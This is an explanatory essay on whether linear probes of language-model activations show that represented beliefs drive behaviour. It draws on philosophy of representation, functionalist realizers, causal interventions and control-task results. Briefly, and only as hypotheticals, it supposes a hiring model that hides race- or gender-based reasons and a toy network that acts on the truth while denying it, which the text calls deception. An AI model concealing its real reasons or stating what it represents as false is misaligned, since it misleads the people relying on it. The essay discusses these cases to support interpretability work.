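# Whether linear probes show that a model's represented beliefs drive its behaviour

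## Probes, belief-like states, and the step from decoding to causing

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. Researchers use probes on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out what information a model represents, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a sentence is true. Probes for truth have drawn particular interest because people are inclined to describe what they detect as the model's beliefs, and then to use those beliefs to explain what the model writes.

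Explaining a model's behaviour by its beliefs would be useful. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a model that interviews job applicants, recommends some of them and gives its reasons. Those reasons might hide decisions based on race or gender, and measuring the model's beliefs would help an employer find out. But a probe can predict a property from a network's activity whether or not that activity affects the network's output. Explaining behaviour by beliefs therefore requires more than a working probe, and how much more depends partly on experiments and partly on what a belief is.

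### Activations and weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model), and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the standard design, each layer adds its result to the vector already there, and engineers call the running total at a given position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that vector. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana".

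The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, which are specific to each input. The weights are the trained parameters that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Philosophers call a belief dispositional if a person holds it even when not thinking about it, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A judgement that the person is making right now is occurrent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's activations would encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights the dispositional ones. On this view, any attitude a probe finds is occurrent, because probes read activations.

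Let h be the activation vector at one layer and one token position. The model then splits into an upstream part, which turns the input into h, and a downstream part, which turns h into an output.

### The linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, the probe is the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w has the same length as h. The product w·h multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which is p, the probe's probability that the property holds. For example, suppose h had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. For h = (1, 0.5), the total is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and p is about 0.88.

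To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on many statements they have labelled true or false, record h for each, and adjust w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes. For a false statement, it is about 0.9 when p = 0.6 and about 4.6 when p = 0.99 (with natural logarithms). The researchers then test the probe on statements not used in training. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts a probe as successful when its average loss on those unseen inputs is below a threshold.

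The vector w is the probe direction. The probe outputs p = 0.5 wherever w·h + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Moving h along w raises p, but moving it any distance at right angles to w doesn't change p. In the example above, h = (2, 2.5) also gives a total of 2, so p is the same. Even when h has thousands of dimensions, p depends only on h's component along w.

To train the probe, researchers supply the labels, the layers up to h produce the activations, and the loss compares the probe's predictions with the labels. Training never uses the model's output, so deleting every layer after h beforehand would give the same probe.

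### Decodable, represented, effective

If the probe does well on the test statements, a reader can too easily accept a series of increasingly strong claims: that truth is decodable from h, that the model represents truth in h, and that this representation affects what the model writes.

Decodability is a claim about information, in a sense that information theory makes exact. The entropy H(Z) of a property Z measures how uncertain its value is, and the conditional entropy H(Z|h) measures how much of the uncertainty remains for someone who has seen h. The difference is the mutual information:

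I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between h and Z. No predictor that uses only h can achieve an expected loss below H(Z|h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus the probe's expected loss. For example, if half the statements are true, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits implies that h carries at least 0.8 bits of information about truth.

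Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, though. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that, under a mild assumption, the vectors of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that mutual information is also symmetrical, so if X carries information about Y, then Y carries just as much about X. This would be an odd feature for representation, since fire would then represent smoke as much as smoke represents fire.

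Some philosophers explain representation in terms of information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that if representing is a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world, and probes bear directly on whether they do. Chalmers distinguishes information principles from use principles. On information principles, what a state represents depends on what brings it about, so a unit in a network represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. On use principles, it depends on the state's effects, so the unit represents cats if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Neither kind of principle seems to be enough alone, and many theorists now appeal to both. Information principles work well for perception but badly for abstract matters such as addition or democracy,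 while use principles tend to leave it indeterminate exactly what a state is about.

Probing shows what information a model's internal state carries but not whether the model uses it, and Chalmers treats this as a general problem with probing. Researchers test for use only when they follow the probe with an intervention, setting the state from outside and watching the output.

Yetman illustrates the gap with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about which inks were available at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates by the map uses the information about the streets, but the information about the inks plays no part in what the person does, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the inks. He sets out four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing,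 the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The meaning of the middle claim, that the model represents truth, therefore depends on the theory of representation. On a purely informational theory, the claim adds little to decodability. On a theory like Yetman's, it includes an effect on behaviour, so a probe alone cannot establish it. Two researchers can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the model represents truth, because they mean different things by "represents". The claim about effects is less ambiguous, or not ambiguous at all, if one specifies the behaviour.

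### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding gives the idea of use a form that an experimenter could at least approximate. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property on some input. She offers these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

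A successful probe shows that the activations h carry information about a property. Showing that the model uses this information requires a counterfactual test, in which researchers reduce the information h carries about the property, leave its information about other properties unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in an expected way. The other information must stay unchanged because the same activations carry information about many properties at once, so a clumsy intervention can damage another property and make the one under test look important. Harding uses a referee's example to show why the way the output gets worse also matters. A model has to continue "the man with the children", and puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing information about singular and plural moves these to 50% each, that is good evidence that the model was using the information. If the model instead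 puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its performance may have suffered, but it still puts 99% on a singular verb.

A further difficulty, which Harding acknowledges, is that nobody knows in advance how the downstream layers decode the property, if they do. She uses probes to stand in for the ways those layers might plausibly decode it, and requires the intervention to work against all of them, though in practice experimenters can test only a sample.

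As an example of misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would shift the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged, and check whether BERT's classification of the sentence improves.

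Yetman thinks that this last criterion is too demanding. Someone who misaligns the Toronto map with their compass will reliably get lost, even though the map is accurate. Whether a representation leads to success or failure depends on the procedure that uses it, so misrepresentation alone explains nothing. He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, when a map should help explain how a person gets from any point in the city to any other. The second objection has some force for beliefs, since a belief that served only one narrow task would be strange. But Harding's restriction is useful for interpreting experiments, because testing whether a model uses a representation in one task gives evidence about that task, and extending the finding to other tasks requires further tests.

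### Four criteria for belief

A representation of grammatical number is not a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a state to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. They can test accuracy only on questions with known answers, such as those about capital cities, and not on whether humans have free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Yet those may be the kinds of questions where one would most like to know what a model thinks.

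Coherence means that the decoded values are logically consistent. If a probe decodes a statement as true, it should decode the statement's negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both that it is even and that it is odd. Early truth probes failed this test when the sentences contained negations.

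Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth with a different code for each subject could still, in a sense, have beliefs, but there would be no single belief-like representation to find.

Use means that the model tends to employ the state in a role appropriate for belief when it produces text. In their example, a prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Suppose researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection. That would be evidence of use, since a false belief about umbrellas would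 worsen the advice in the same way.

A researcher needs only probe readings to check coherence and uniformity, and needs an answer key as well to check accuracy. Of the four requirements, only use concerns what happens downstream of h. A state could therefore fully meet the other three without affecting the model's output.

This condition is also the hardest to test. If researchers edit a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should then prefer "is" to "are". The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on whatever else is at work in the model, which is mostly unknown. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a system that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they produce very different text. For this reason, Yetman finds their condition too loose and would have it specify a causal role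 in a mechanism and the robust behaviour that the role supports. That seems right, but experimenters would still not know most of what else is at work in the model.

### The model's own beliefs and the beliefs it attributes

Language models process a lot of text about what people think. For example, a prompt might state that Maria believes the museum opens at nine, while the notice on its door gives ten. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of both times, Maria's to predict when she will set out and the notice's to predict that she will find the door locked. The nine o'clock opening is an attributed belief, because the model represents it as something Maria believes. The model represents the ten o'clock opening as true, which makes that representation the candidate for a belief-like state of the model's own.

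A probe can track what a character believes instead of what is true, or the reverse, whenever the training data do not separate the two. If every character in the training stories is well informed, the labels "this is true" and "the character believes this" coincide on every example, so the training loss favours neither. The same problem arises outside fiction with widely held beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that can coincide with truth on the settled facts that researchers have to use. Checking for coherence doesn't rule out this property either, because what most Westerners believe about everyday matters is roughly consistent.

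Researchers who intervene on a model can still mistake a character's belief for the model's own. Editing the state that encodes Maria's belief that the museum opens at nine may well change the story, since the model uses that state to write what she does next, but the state is still not the model's own view of when the museum opens. To separate the two, researchers need inputs on which the character's belief and the facts disagree, and behaviour that depends on only one of them. They can also mistake one attitude for another. Chalmers stresses that a system might represent the same proposition as a belief, as a goal, or as a supposition made for the sake of argument, with very different effects on its behaviour.

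### Observing a state and setting it

The difference between predicting behaviour and causing it can be put in symbols. Let B be 1 when the probe reads a state as "true" and 0 when it reads it as "false", and let Y be a number that describes the output. An observer who records many runs can calculate

E[Y | B = 1] − E[Y | B = 0]

where E stands for the average. This compares the runs in which B happened to be 1 with those in which it happened to be 0. An experimenter who can reach into the model calculates something else:

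E[Y | do(B = 1)] − E[Y | do(B = 0)]

The expression do(B = 1) means that the experimenter sets B to 1 whatever the input and lets the downstream layers run normally. This overrides the usual causes of B, so variables that correlate with B only because of a shared cause do not change.

A probe can decode a value that has no effect on a network's output, as a tiny network shows. Its one hidden layer holds two numbers, b and c (b here is an activation, not the constant in the probe formula). Each is +1 or −1, equally often, and they agree on 90% of inputs. The output is c, regardless of b.

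| b | c | Share of inputs | Output | Output after flipping b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 | −1 |

A probe with w = (5, 0) and a constant of zero reads b perfectly, with p at 0.993 whenever b is +1 and 0.007 whenever b is −1. Its reading also predicts the output 90% of the time. The average output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when b is +1 and −0.8 when b is −1, so the observed difference is 1.6 out of a possible 2. If we instead set b by hand, the output still equals c, which averages zero whichever value we give b, so the difference under intervention is 0 − 0 = 0. The last column shows that flipping b doesn't change the output on any input, so the zero is not the result of opposite effects cancelling out in the average.

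To see why this matters for belief, let b stand for whether a statement is true, c for whether most people would say it is true, and an output of +1 for the model affirming it. The model affirms what most people would say, and its representation of truth has no effect on its output. Yet a probe can read that representation perfectly, and the reading correctly predicts whether the model affirms a statement nine times in ten. From these results, it would be natural but wrong to conclude that the model affirms statements because it represents them as true.

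A researcher could have found this out without intervening, but only if they already suspected c. They could then have checked the 10% of inputs on which b and c disagree, where the output always follows c. If b and c agreed on every input, observation alone could not distinguish them.

The same network illustrates two ways that interventions can mislead. If the experimenter's edit to b also pushes c across zero, the output flips and the experimenter wrongly attributes the change to b. Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties alone should prevent this mistake. Averages can also hide a real effect. If the network's output is instead b times c, flipping b reverses the output on every input, but the average output is zero under both do(B = 1) and do(B = 0) because the reversals cancel out. An average effect of zero is therefore weaker evidence that b has no effect than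 finding that the output doesn't change on any input.

In the original network, b does nothing because the weights after the hidden layer multiply it by zero. If they multiplied it by a large enough number, the same activation would determine what the model affirms, and the same probe would read it equally well. In cases like this, philosophers of mind distinguish the core realizer of a state, which appears and disappears with it, from the total realizer, which also includes the surrounding structure that gives the state its causal role.

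## Core and total realizers of a belief

The distinction between core and total realizers comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a pain, a desire or a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning. If the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) plays this role in humans, then humans are in pain when their C-fibres fire. A Martian with a different internal state in the same role would also be in pain. Philosophers say that the physical state realizes the pain, and they call pain multiply realizable because different physical states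 can realize it.

A belief's role also involves other mental states. Most people who believe that it's going to rain will take an umbrella, but Gene, the encyclopedia's example, enjoys singing in the rain and may leave his at home. Functionalists therefore define mental states together. They write down a theory of how the states interact, replace each mental term with a variable, and claim that some set of states interacts in this way. This claim is called a Ramsey sentence. A tiny one for a belief-like state would be "There is a state x that is +1 when the input statement is true, and that makes the system affirm the statement when it is +1." A probe's accuracy is evidence for the first half, about what causes x, but not for the half about x's effects.

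### What the core leaves out

Sydney Shoemaker distinguished core from total realizations in *Some Varieties of Functionalism* (1981). Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, explains the distinction with Shoemaker's example of pain. The firing of C-fibres is at best a partial realization of pain. Other parts of the nervous system are also active when someone is in pain, and without their activity the C-fibres would not have the effects by which functionalists define pain. Wilson describes the core realization as a state of the part of the system "most readily identifiable as playing a crucial causal role" in producing or sustaining the property, and the total realization as a larger state of the system that includes the core and guarantees the property.

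If a person's blood pressure is 120/80, the core realization is the condition of the heart and arteries. That condition doesn't guarantee 120/80 by itself, because blood pressure also depends on the rest of the circulatory system, so the total realization includes the rest of that system. It doesn't include the person's brown hair, which isn't part of the circulatory system. Wilson also leaves out the oxygen in the air, which he counts as a background condition because the system needs it to function at all.

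Wilson acknowledges that his wording makes the core depend partly on what investigators notice and which questions they ask. If the core is instead whatever appears and disappears with the state, then what counts as the core depends on which cases one compares. C-fibre firing comes and goes over a day in one person's life while the wiring stays much the same, but the wiring also varies across people with different nervous systems.

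In a thought experiment by Michael Antony, the core stays in place while part of the surrounding structure is removed. Bartlett's *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience* describes the case. The pain region of Sam's brain becomes active and sends a signal towards the region that plans actions such as finding some aspirin. When the signal is halfway there, an imaginary device disables the planning region. The activity in the pain region is the same as before, but it can no longer lead to a plan. If leading to such plans is essential to pain, functionalism implies that Sam is no longer in pain, even though the device affected only an inactive part of his brain. A functionalist might reply that losing one connection isn't enough to end the pain, but then Antony can disable as many other regions as the role requires.

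Antony and Bartlett use Sam's case to argue against functionalism about conscious experience. Bartlett argues that disabling the planning region could not affect Sam's immediate thoughts or behaviour, and so could not end his pain. This argument is less persuasive for belief than for pain, because it is hard to see why a representation of the weather that could no longer affect planning, speech or inference should still count as a belief.

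Antony rejects the objection that the pain region keeps its disposition to cause planning, just as a fragile vase remains fragile inside thick bubble wrap. By that standard, he argues, anything could realize pain. The temperature of his cup of coffee would also cause planning if someone connected the cup to the right equipment. Similarly, any activation in a network would affect what the model affirms if the weights after it were suitably different. That possibility alone can't make the activation a belief, because the connections have to actually exist.

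### Which realizer is the mental state?

Since pain comes and goes with the firing of C-fibres, it is tempting to say that in humans pain simply is that firing. Functionalists disagree about this. Endicott (2007), in *Nomic-Role Nonreductionism*, contrasts first-order functionalism, which is a form of reductive physicalism, with the second-order version. First-order functionalists identify pain with the physical property that occupies the role. For second-order functionalists, pain is the property of having some physical property or other that occupies it, so it is distinct from C-fibre firing even in humans. (Philosophers who treat belief as a pattern in behaviour start from neither.)

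Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, argues that mental states are core realizers. He wants to reduce mental kinds to physical kinds, which is difficult if very different machinery can realize the same mental state. He compares mental states to digital video displays. LCD and cathode-ray screens use different mechanisms, but both have a component that displays the video by lighting up pixels. If we identify the display with that component, differences in the surrounding machinery are no longer an obstacle to reduction. By analogy, a belief in a network would be the activation, and the weights that read it would be part of the surrounding machinery.

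Pober still holds that a core realizer is the mental state it is because of its relation to a role that common-sense psychology describes. Finding the core therefore doesn't show that one has found a belief.

Wilson argues that often no single realizer is both sufficient for the property it realizes and made up entirely of physical states inside the individual, though he thinks most physicalists hold that realizers are both. The core realizer is inside the individual but isn't sufficient, while the total realization is sufficient, at least given the background conditions, but can extend beyond the individual. For example, two physically identical animals can differ in fitness because they live in different environments, so the total realization of an animal's fitness must include something like its niche. Wilson thinks beliefs are similar, and concludes that realization depends on context.

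A defender of the standard view could keep the realizer small by treating everything else as background. Wilson replies that a single neuron could then be a total realizer of pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given the right background for each. This reply is strong, and it would apply equally to a single activation in a network.

Chalmers raises the possibility that what an AI system represents depends on its environment. A system might then represent water only if it has an appropriate causal connection to water, and examining its internal workings would not be enough to tell whether it does. He suggests that researchers could take the environment into account where they know the relevant facts, or study only "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. Narrow content seems enough to explain what a model writes, because anything outside the model can affect the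 output only through the input and the weights.

For that purpose, the choice between core and total realizers also matters less than it might appear, because both require the same evidence. If the belief is the core realizer, an explanation of behaviour has to add that the surrounding structure lets the core have its usual effects. If the belief is the total realizer, one has to know about that structure before saying that the model has the belief.

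### One activation in three networks

A network with one activation b and one output weight w makes this concrete:

y = w·b

Let b be +1 when the input statement is true and −1 when it is false. An output of +1 means that the network affirms the statement, −1 that it denies it, and 0 that it does neither. Now take three copies that are identical up to b and differ only in w. In each copy, the effect of setting b is

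E[Y | do(b = +1)] − E[Y | do(b = −1)] = w − (−w) = 2w

The probe p = sigmoid(5b) gives the same readings in all three.

| w | Output when b = +1 | Output when b = −1 | Probe's p when b = +1 | Effect of setting b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.993 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.993 | −2 |

If b = +1 is the core realizer of a belief that the statement is true, all three copies contain the core realizer but have different total realizers. The middle copy is much like Sam after the device has disabled his planning region. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that philosophers who follow Jerry Fodor require a representation to have causal powers. They would therefore deny that b represents anything in the middle copy.

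Endicott describes the relation between core and surroundings by proposing that a physical realizer is an INUS condition for the mental property, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In the table, b = +1 is an INUS condition for an output of +1. It isn't sufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of the combination b = +1 and w = +1, which is sufficient. That combination isn't necessary, because b = −1 and w = −1 also gives an output of +1.

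For the last combination, suppose a fourth network reverses the coding, with b = −1 for true statements, and has w = −1. It affirms every truth and denies every falsehood, as the first copy does, but a probe trained on the first copy would misclassify every statement in the fourth. A core and its role can each vary without the other, so a probe direction from one model is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in another.

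The copy with w = −1 is also harder to interpret than the others, because it denies a statement whenever b is +1. One could say that it represents the facts correctly and states the opposite, or that its +1 state, given its effect on the output, represents the statement as false. A single output can't settle this, just as Gene's missing umbrella can't show what he believes about the rain. A second output could help. Suppose the network also chooses actions by a = v·b, where a = +1 is the choice that suits a true statement and a = −1 the choice that suits a false one. The probe on b gives the same reading whether v is +1 or −1, but the natural interpretation changes. With v = +1, the network acts on the truth while denying it, which looks like deception. With v = −1, it both speaks and acts as if true statements were false, which is more naturally interpreted as a false belief.

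### A probe as an index within one model

Probes can still be a useful guide to behaviour. Within one copy, w is the same on every input. If w is +1, the output always equals b, so a researcher who reads b can predict what the network will affirm. The reading also helps to explain the affirmation, because setting b to the other value would have reversed it. Similarly, a fuel gauge measures only the level of fuel in the tank, so it would read the same if someone had cut the fuel line. But in a car that runs properly, the driver can use it to estimate how much further the car can go.

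The probe's training never uses the output, so it doesn't reveal w. The researcher could find w by setting b on a few inputs and observing the output. They could then rely on the probe alone as long as w stayed the same.

People easily forget a factor that never changes. Biologists can leave out the environment when they say that an organism has a 0.7 probability of surviving, because the environment usually acts as a constant in their work. Wilson points out that the number is still meaningless without an environment. Similarly, "b makes the network affirm the statement" is true of the first copy only because of that copy's output weight.

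Within one trained model, it is often reasonable to assume that w is constant, since the weights stay fixed while the model processes inputs. The assumption can fail when developers train the model further. If they change only the layers after b, the probe will be exactly as accurate as before on the same inputs, even if b's effects have changed. Researchers can test the assumption by altering the weights, or the routes by which later layers read a state, but this requires more than probing.

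### Occurrent and dispositional beliefs

Chalmers proposes that activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. The distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief isn't the same as the distinction between a core and what surrounds it, though the two seem to fit together well. On this reading, an activation such as b would be the core of a judgement that the model is making now, and the weights would be the surrounding structure.

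Different weights do different things. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. Some of its weights contain the information about Paris and help produce an activation that represents it. Others turn that activation into an answer, and might do the same for the capital of any country. Only the first set resembles a dispositional belief about Paris. Those weights are the core realizer of that belief, because they change when the model learns the fact or loses it through further training. What counts as the core realizer therefore depends on whether we are following a model through a single prompt or through its training.

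The surrounding structure also contains other activations. Consider a network with the formula

y = g·b

where g is a second activation that depends on the prompt. Suppose g is +1 when the prompt asks whether the statement is true, −1 when it asks for a lie about the statement, and 0 when it asks for something unrelated, such as a translation. (In the last case, some other part of the network produces the answer.) The weights are the same throughout, but b has the three different roles that it had in the table. Real language models contain many products of this kind. In attention, for instance, the model computes from its activations how strongly to draw on each earlier position, and multiplies the information from that position by the result.

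If 80% of prompts ask for the truth, 10% for a lie and 10% for a translation, the average value of g is 0.7. The average effect of setting b is twice that, 1.4, although no single prompt has that effect. If researchers test the network only on prompts that ask for the truth, they will find an effect of 2 every time and see no sign that it could differ on other prompts. A probe can therefore be a good predictor of behaviour on one type of prompt and a bad one on another, without any change to the network's weights.

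Finally, some information lasts for a whole conversation without being in the weights. If a user mentions at the start that the museum opens at ten, a model can use that fact many sentences later, because the activations from the earlier text remain available to attention. While the model is writing about something else, the information is available but not in use, which is the usual mark of a dispositional belief, yet it exists only in activations.

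### Do distributed networks contain separate beliefs?

So far, b has been a single number with a single meaning. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some neural networks nothing corresponds to an individual belief. They claimed that common-sense psychology treats beliefs as functionally separate states that have contents and cause behaviour. For example, Alice might have two reasons for going to her office: to use her email and to talk to her research assistant. We assume that on a particular day she might have gone for only one of these reasons, although she had both.

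To show that networks need not work like this, they trained a small one to classify sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. They trained a second network on the same propositions and one more. Its weights were all different from the first's, and each network stored the information about all its propositions across the same connections. They could find no feature common to both networks that amounted to believing that dogs have fur. It also didn't seem to make sense to ask which of the stored propositions had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory turned out to work this way, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them would not exist.

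One reply is that the belief is the pattern of activations that appears when the network processes the proposition. They answered that people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things, whereas these patterns last only a moment. This is a good answer for dispositional beliefs, but it doesn't rule out separate occurrent beliefs, which are the only kind a probe is used to detect. Andy Clark replied that even when a network's individual weights look like a jumble, one can find order at a higher level of description, for instance by grouping its activation patterns statistically. Chalmers also holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them.

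Clark's reply seems right about activations, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network stores b (whether a statement is true) and c (whether most people would say it is) in two units:

h = (b + c, b − c)

Both units depend on both properties, so neither is "the unit for truth". If the output is the sum of the two units, it equals 2b. Adding 1 to both units raises b by 1, leaves c unchanged, and raises the output by 2. Adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second raises c by 1 and leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore depends on b and not on c, even though both are stored in the same units, and this answers the question about Alice's reasons in this case. When a property is stored this way, a probe direction can pick out something whose effect on the output is separate from that of other properties in the same units.

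Changing a single output weight alters the effects of both b and c. Both weights are originally 1. If we change the first to 2, the output becomes 2(b + c) + (b − c) = 3b + c, which increases the effect of b and gives c an effect it did not have before. The argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon therefore still has some force for beliefs stored in weights, even if separate occurrent states exist in the activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether such states exist in a particular language model.

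### Triggering causes, structuring causes and constant backgrounds

If b affects the output only because w has a certain value, a full explanation of the output should also include how w came to have that value. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. In a thermostat, a fall in temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set up the thermostat so that a bent strip turns on the furnace, such as an electrician's wiring. Dretske thought that learning can be a structuring cause in animals. An internal state comes to control a movement because it indicates some fact about the world, and what it indicates then helps to explain the behaviour.

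In the network y = w·b, training can play this part. Let t be the output that the training data reward, either +1 or −1, and suppose that training minimizes the average of (t − w·b)² while b stays as it is. Both t² and b² always equal 1, so this average is

1 − 2w·E[tb] + w²

It is smallest when w = E[tb], the correlation between b and the rewarded output (assuming true and false statements are equally common). If the rewarded outputs affirm truths and deny falsehoods 90% of the time, and do the opposite 10% of the time, w is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the rewarded outputs are unrelated to truth, w is 0, and if they are always the opposite of the truth, w is −1.

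In the first of these cases, w is positive because b carries information about truth and training rewards outputs that match the truth. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that a model affirms a statement because it represents the statement as true. The state triggers the affirmation, and training gave it that effect because of the information it carried. If instead the layer also contains c and training rewards agreement with popular opinion, so that y = w₁b + w₂c and t = c, the average error is smallest when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The trained network's output then follows c, whatever b is.

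An experimenter who sets b learns only about the triggering cause. To find the structuring cause, they would have to look at the training. The training history doesn't matter for predicting the next output, since two networks with the same weights and input behave identically, even if training produced one and chance the other. The history matters more to Dretske's question of whether the content of the state, and not merely its physical properties, explains what the network does.

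On the interventionist theory that James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), w is a cause of the output even though it is the same every time the model runs. The theory is roughly that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. The intervention need only be possible, so a factor that never varies can still be a cause. Oxygen is a cause of a fire in a room that always contains oxygen, because removing it would have prevented the fire. Likewise, changing w from +1 to −1 while b stays at +1 reverses the output, so w is a cause, as b is.

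Whether an explanation should mention b or w depends on the comparison. If one network affirms one statement and denies another, the difference lies in b. If two networks respond differently to the same statement even though a probe gives the same reading in both, the difference lies in w. Someone who explains a single model's behaviour by its beliefs is usually making the first kind of comparison, and can then treat w as background, although w still determines the size and direction of b's effect.

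Woodward also treats a causal relation as more stable the more background conditions can change while it still holds. With y = b, the relation between b and the output holds for every statement and prompt as long as the weights stay the same. With y = g·b, b is also a cause of the output, but its effect reverses when a prompt asks for a lie. Explaining a particular answer in the second network therefore requires the value of g on that prompt as well as b, and a truth probe measures only b.

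## What a successful probe shows by itself

A truth probe's accuracy on new statements is some evidence that the model uses the property the probe detects, because a model has to represent a property to use it. This evidence is weaker the more often probes also succeed on properties that a model doesn't use.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the property being probed. The probe may have learned to predict the labels from activations that do little more than identify the input. It may be detecting another property that correlates with the labels. Or the activations may encode the property, but only as a by-product of processing that serves another purpose.

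### Control tasks

Suppose a model's activations only identified each word. With enough labelled examples, a probe could still learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would score well on parts of speech, but the knowledge of grammar would be in the probe rather than in the activations.

To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using vectors from a language model called ELMo. They also created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and using the tag memorized for it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

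| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorize arbitrary tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorizes less, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but it still memorizes a lot, with 71.2% accuracy on the arbitrary tags.

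Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6%), but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word is present from the first layer, and that probes exploit this. They also ran ELMo's initial word vectors through a network with random, untrained weights. A linear probe on that network's output reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that training had taught ELMo's second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

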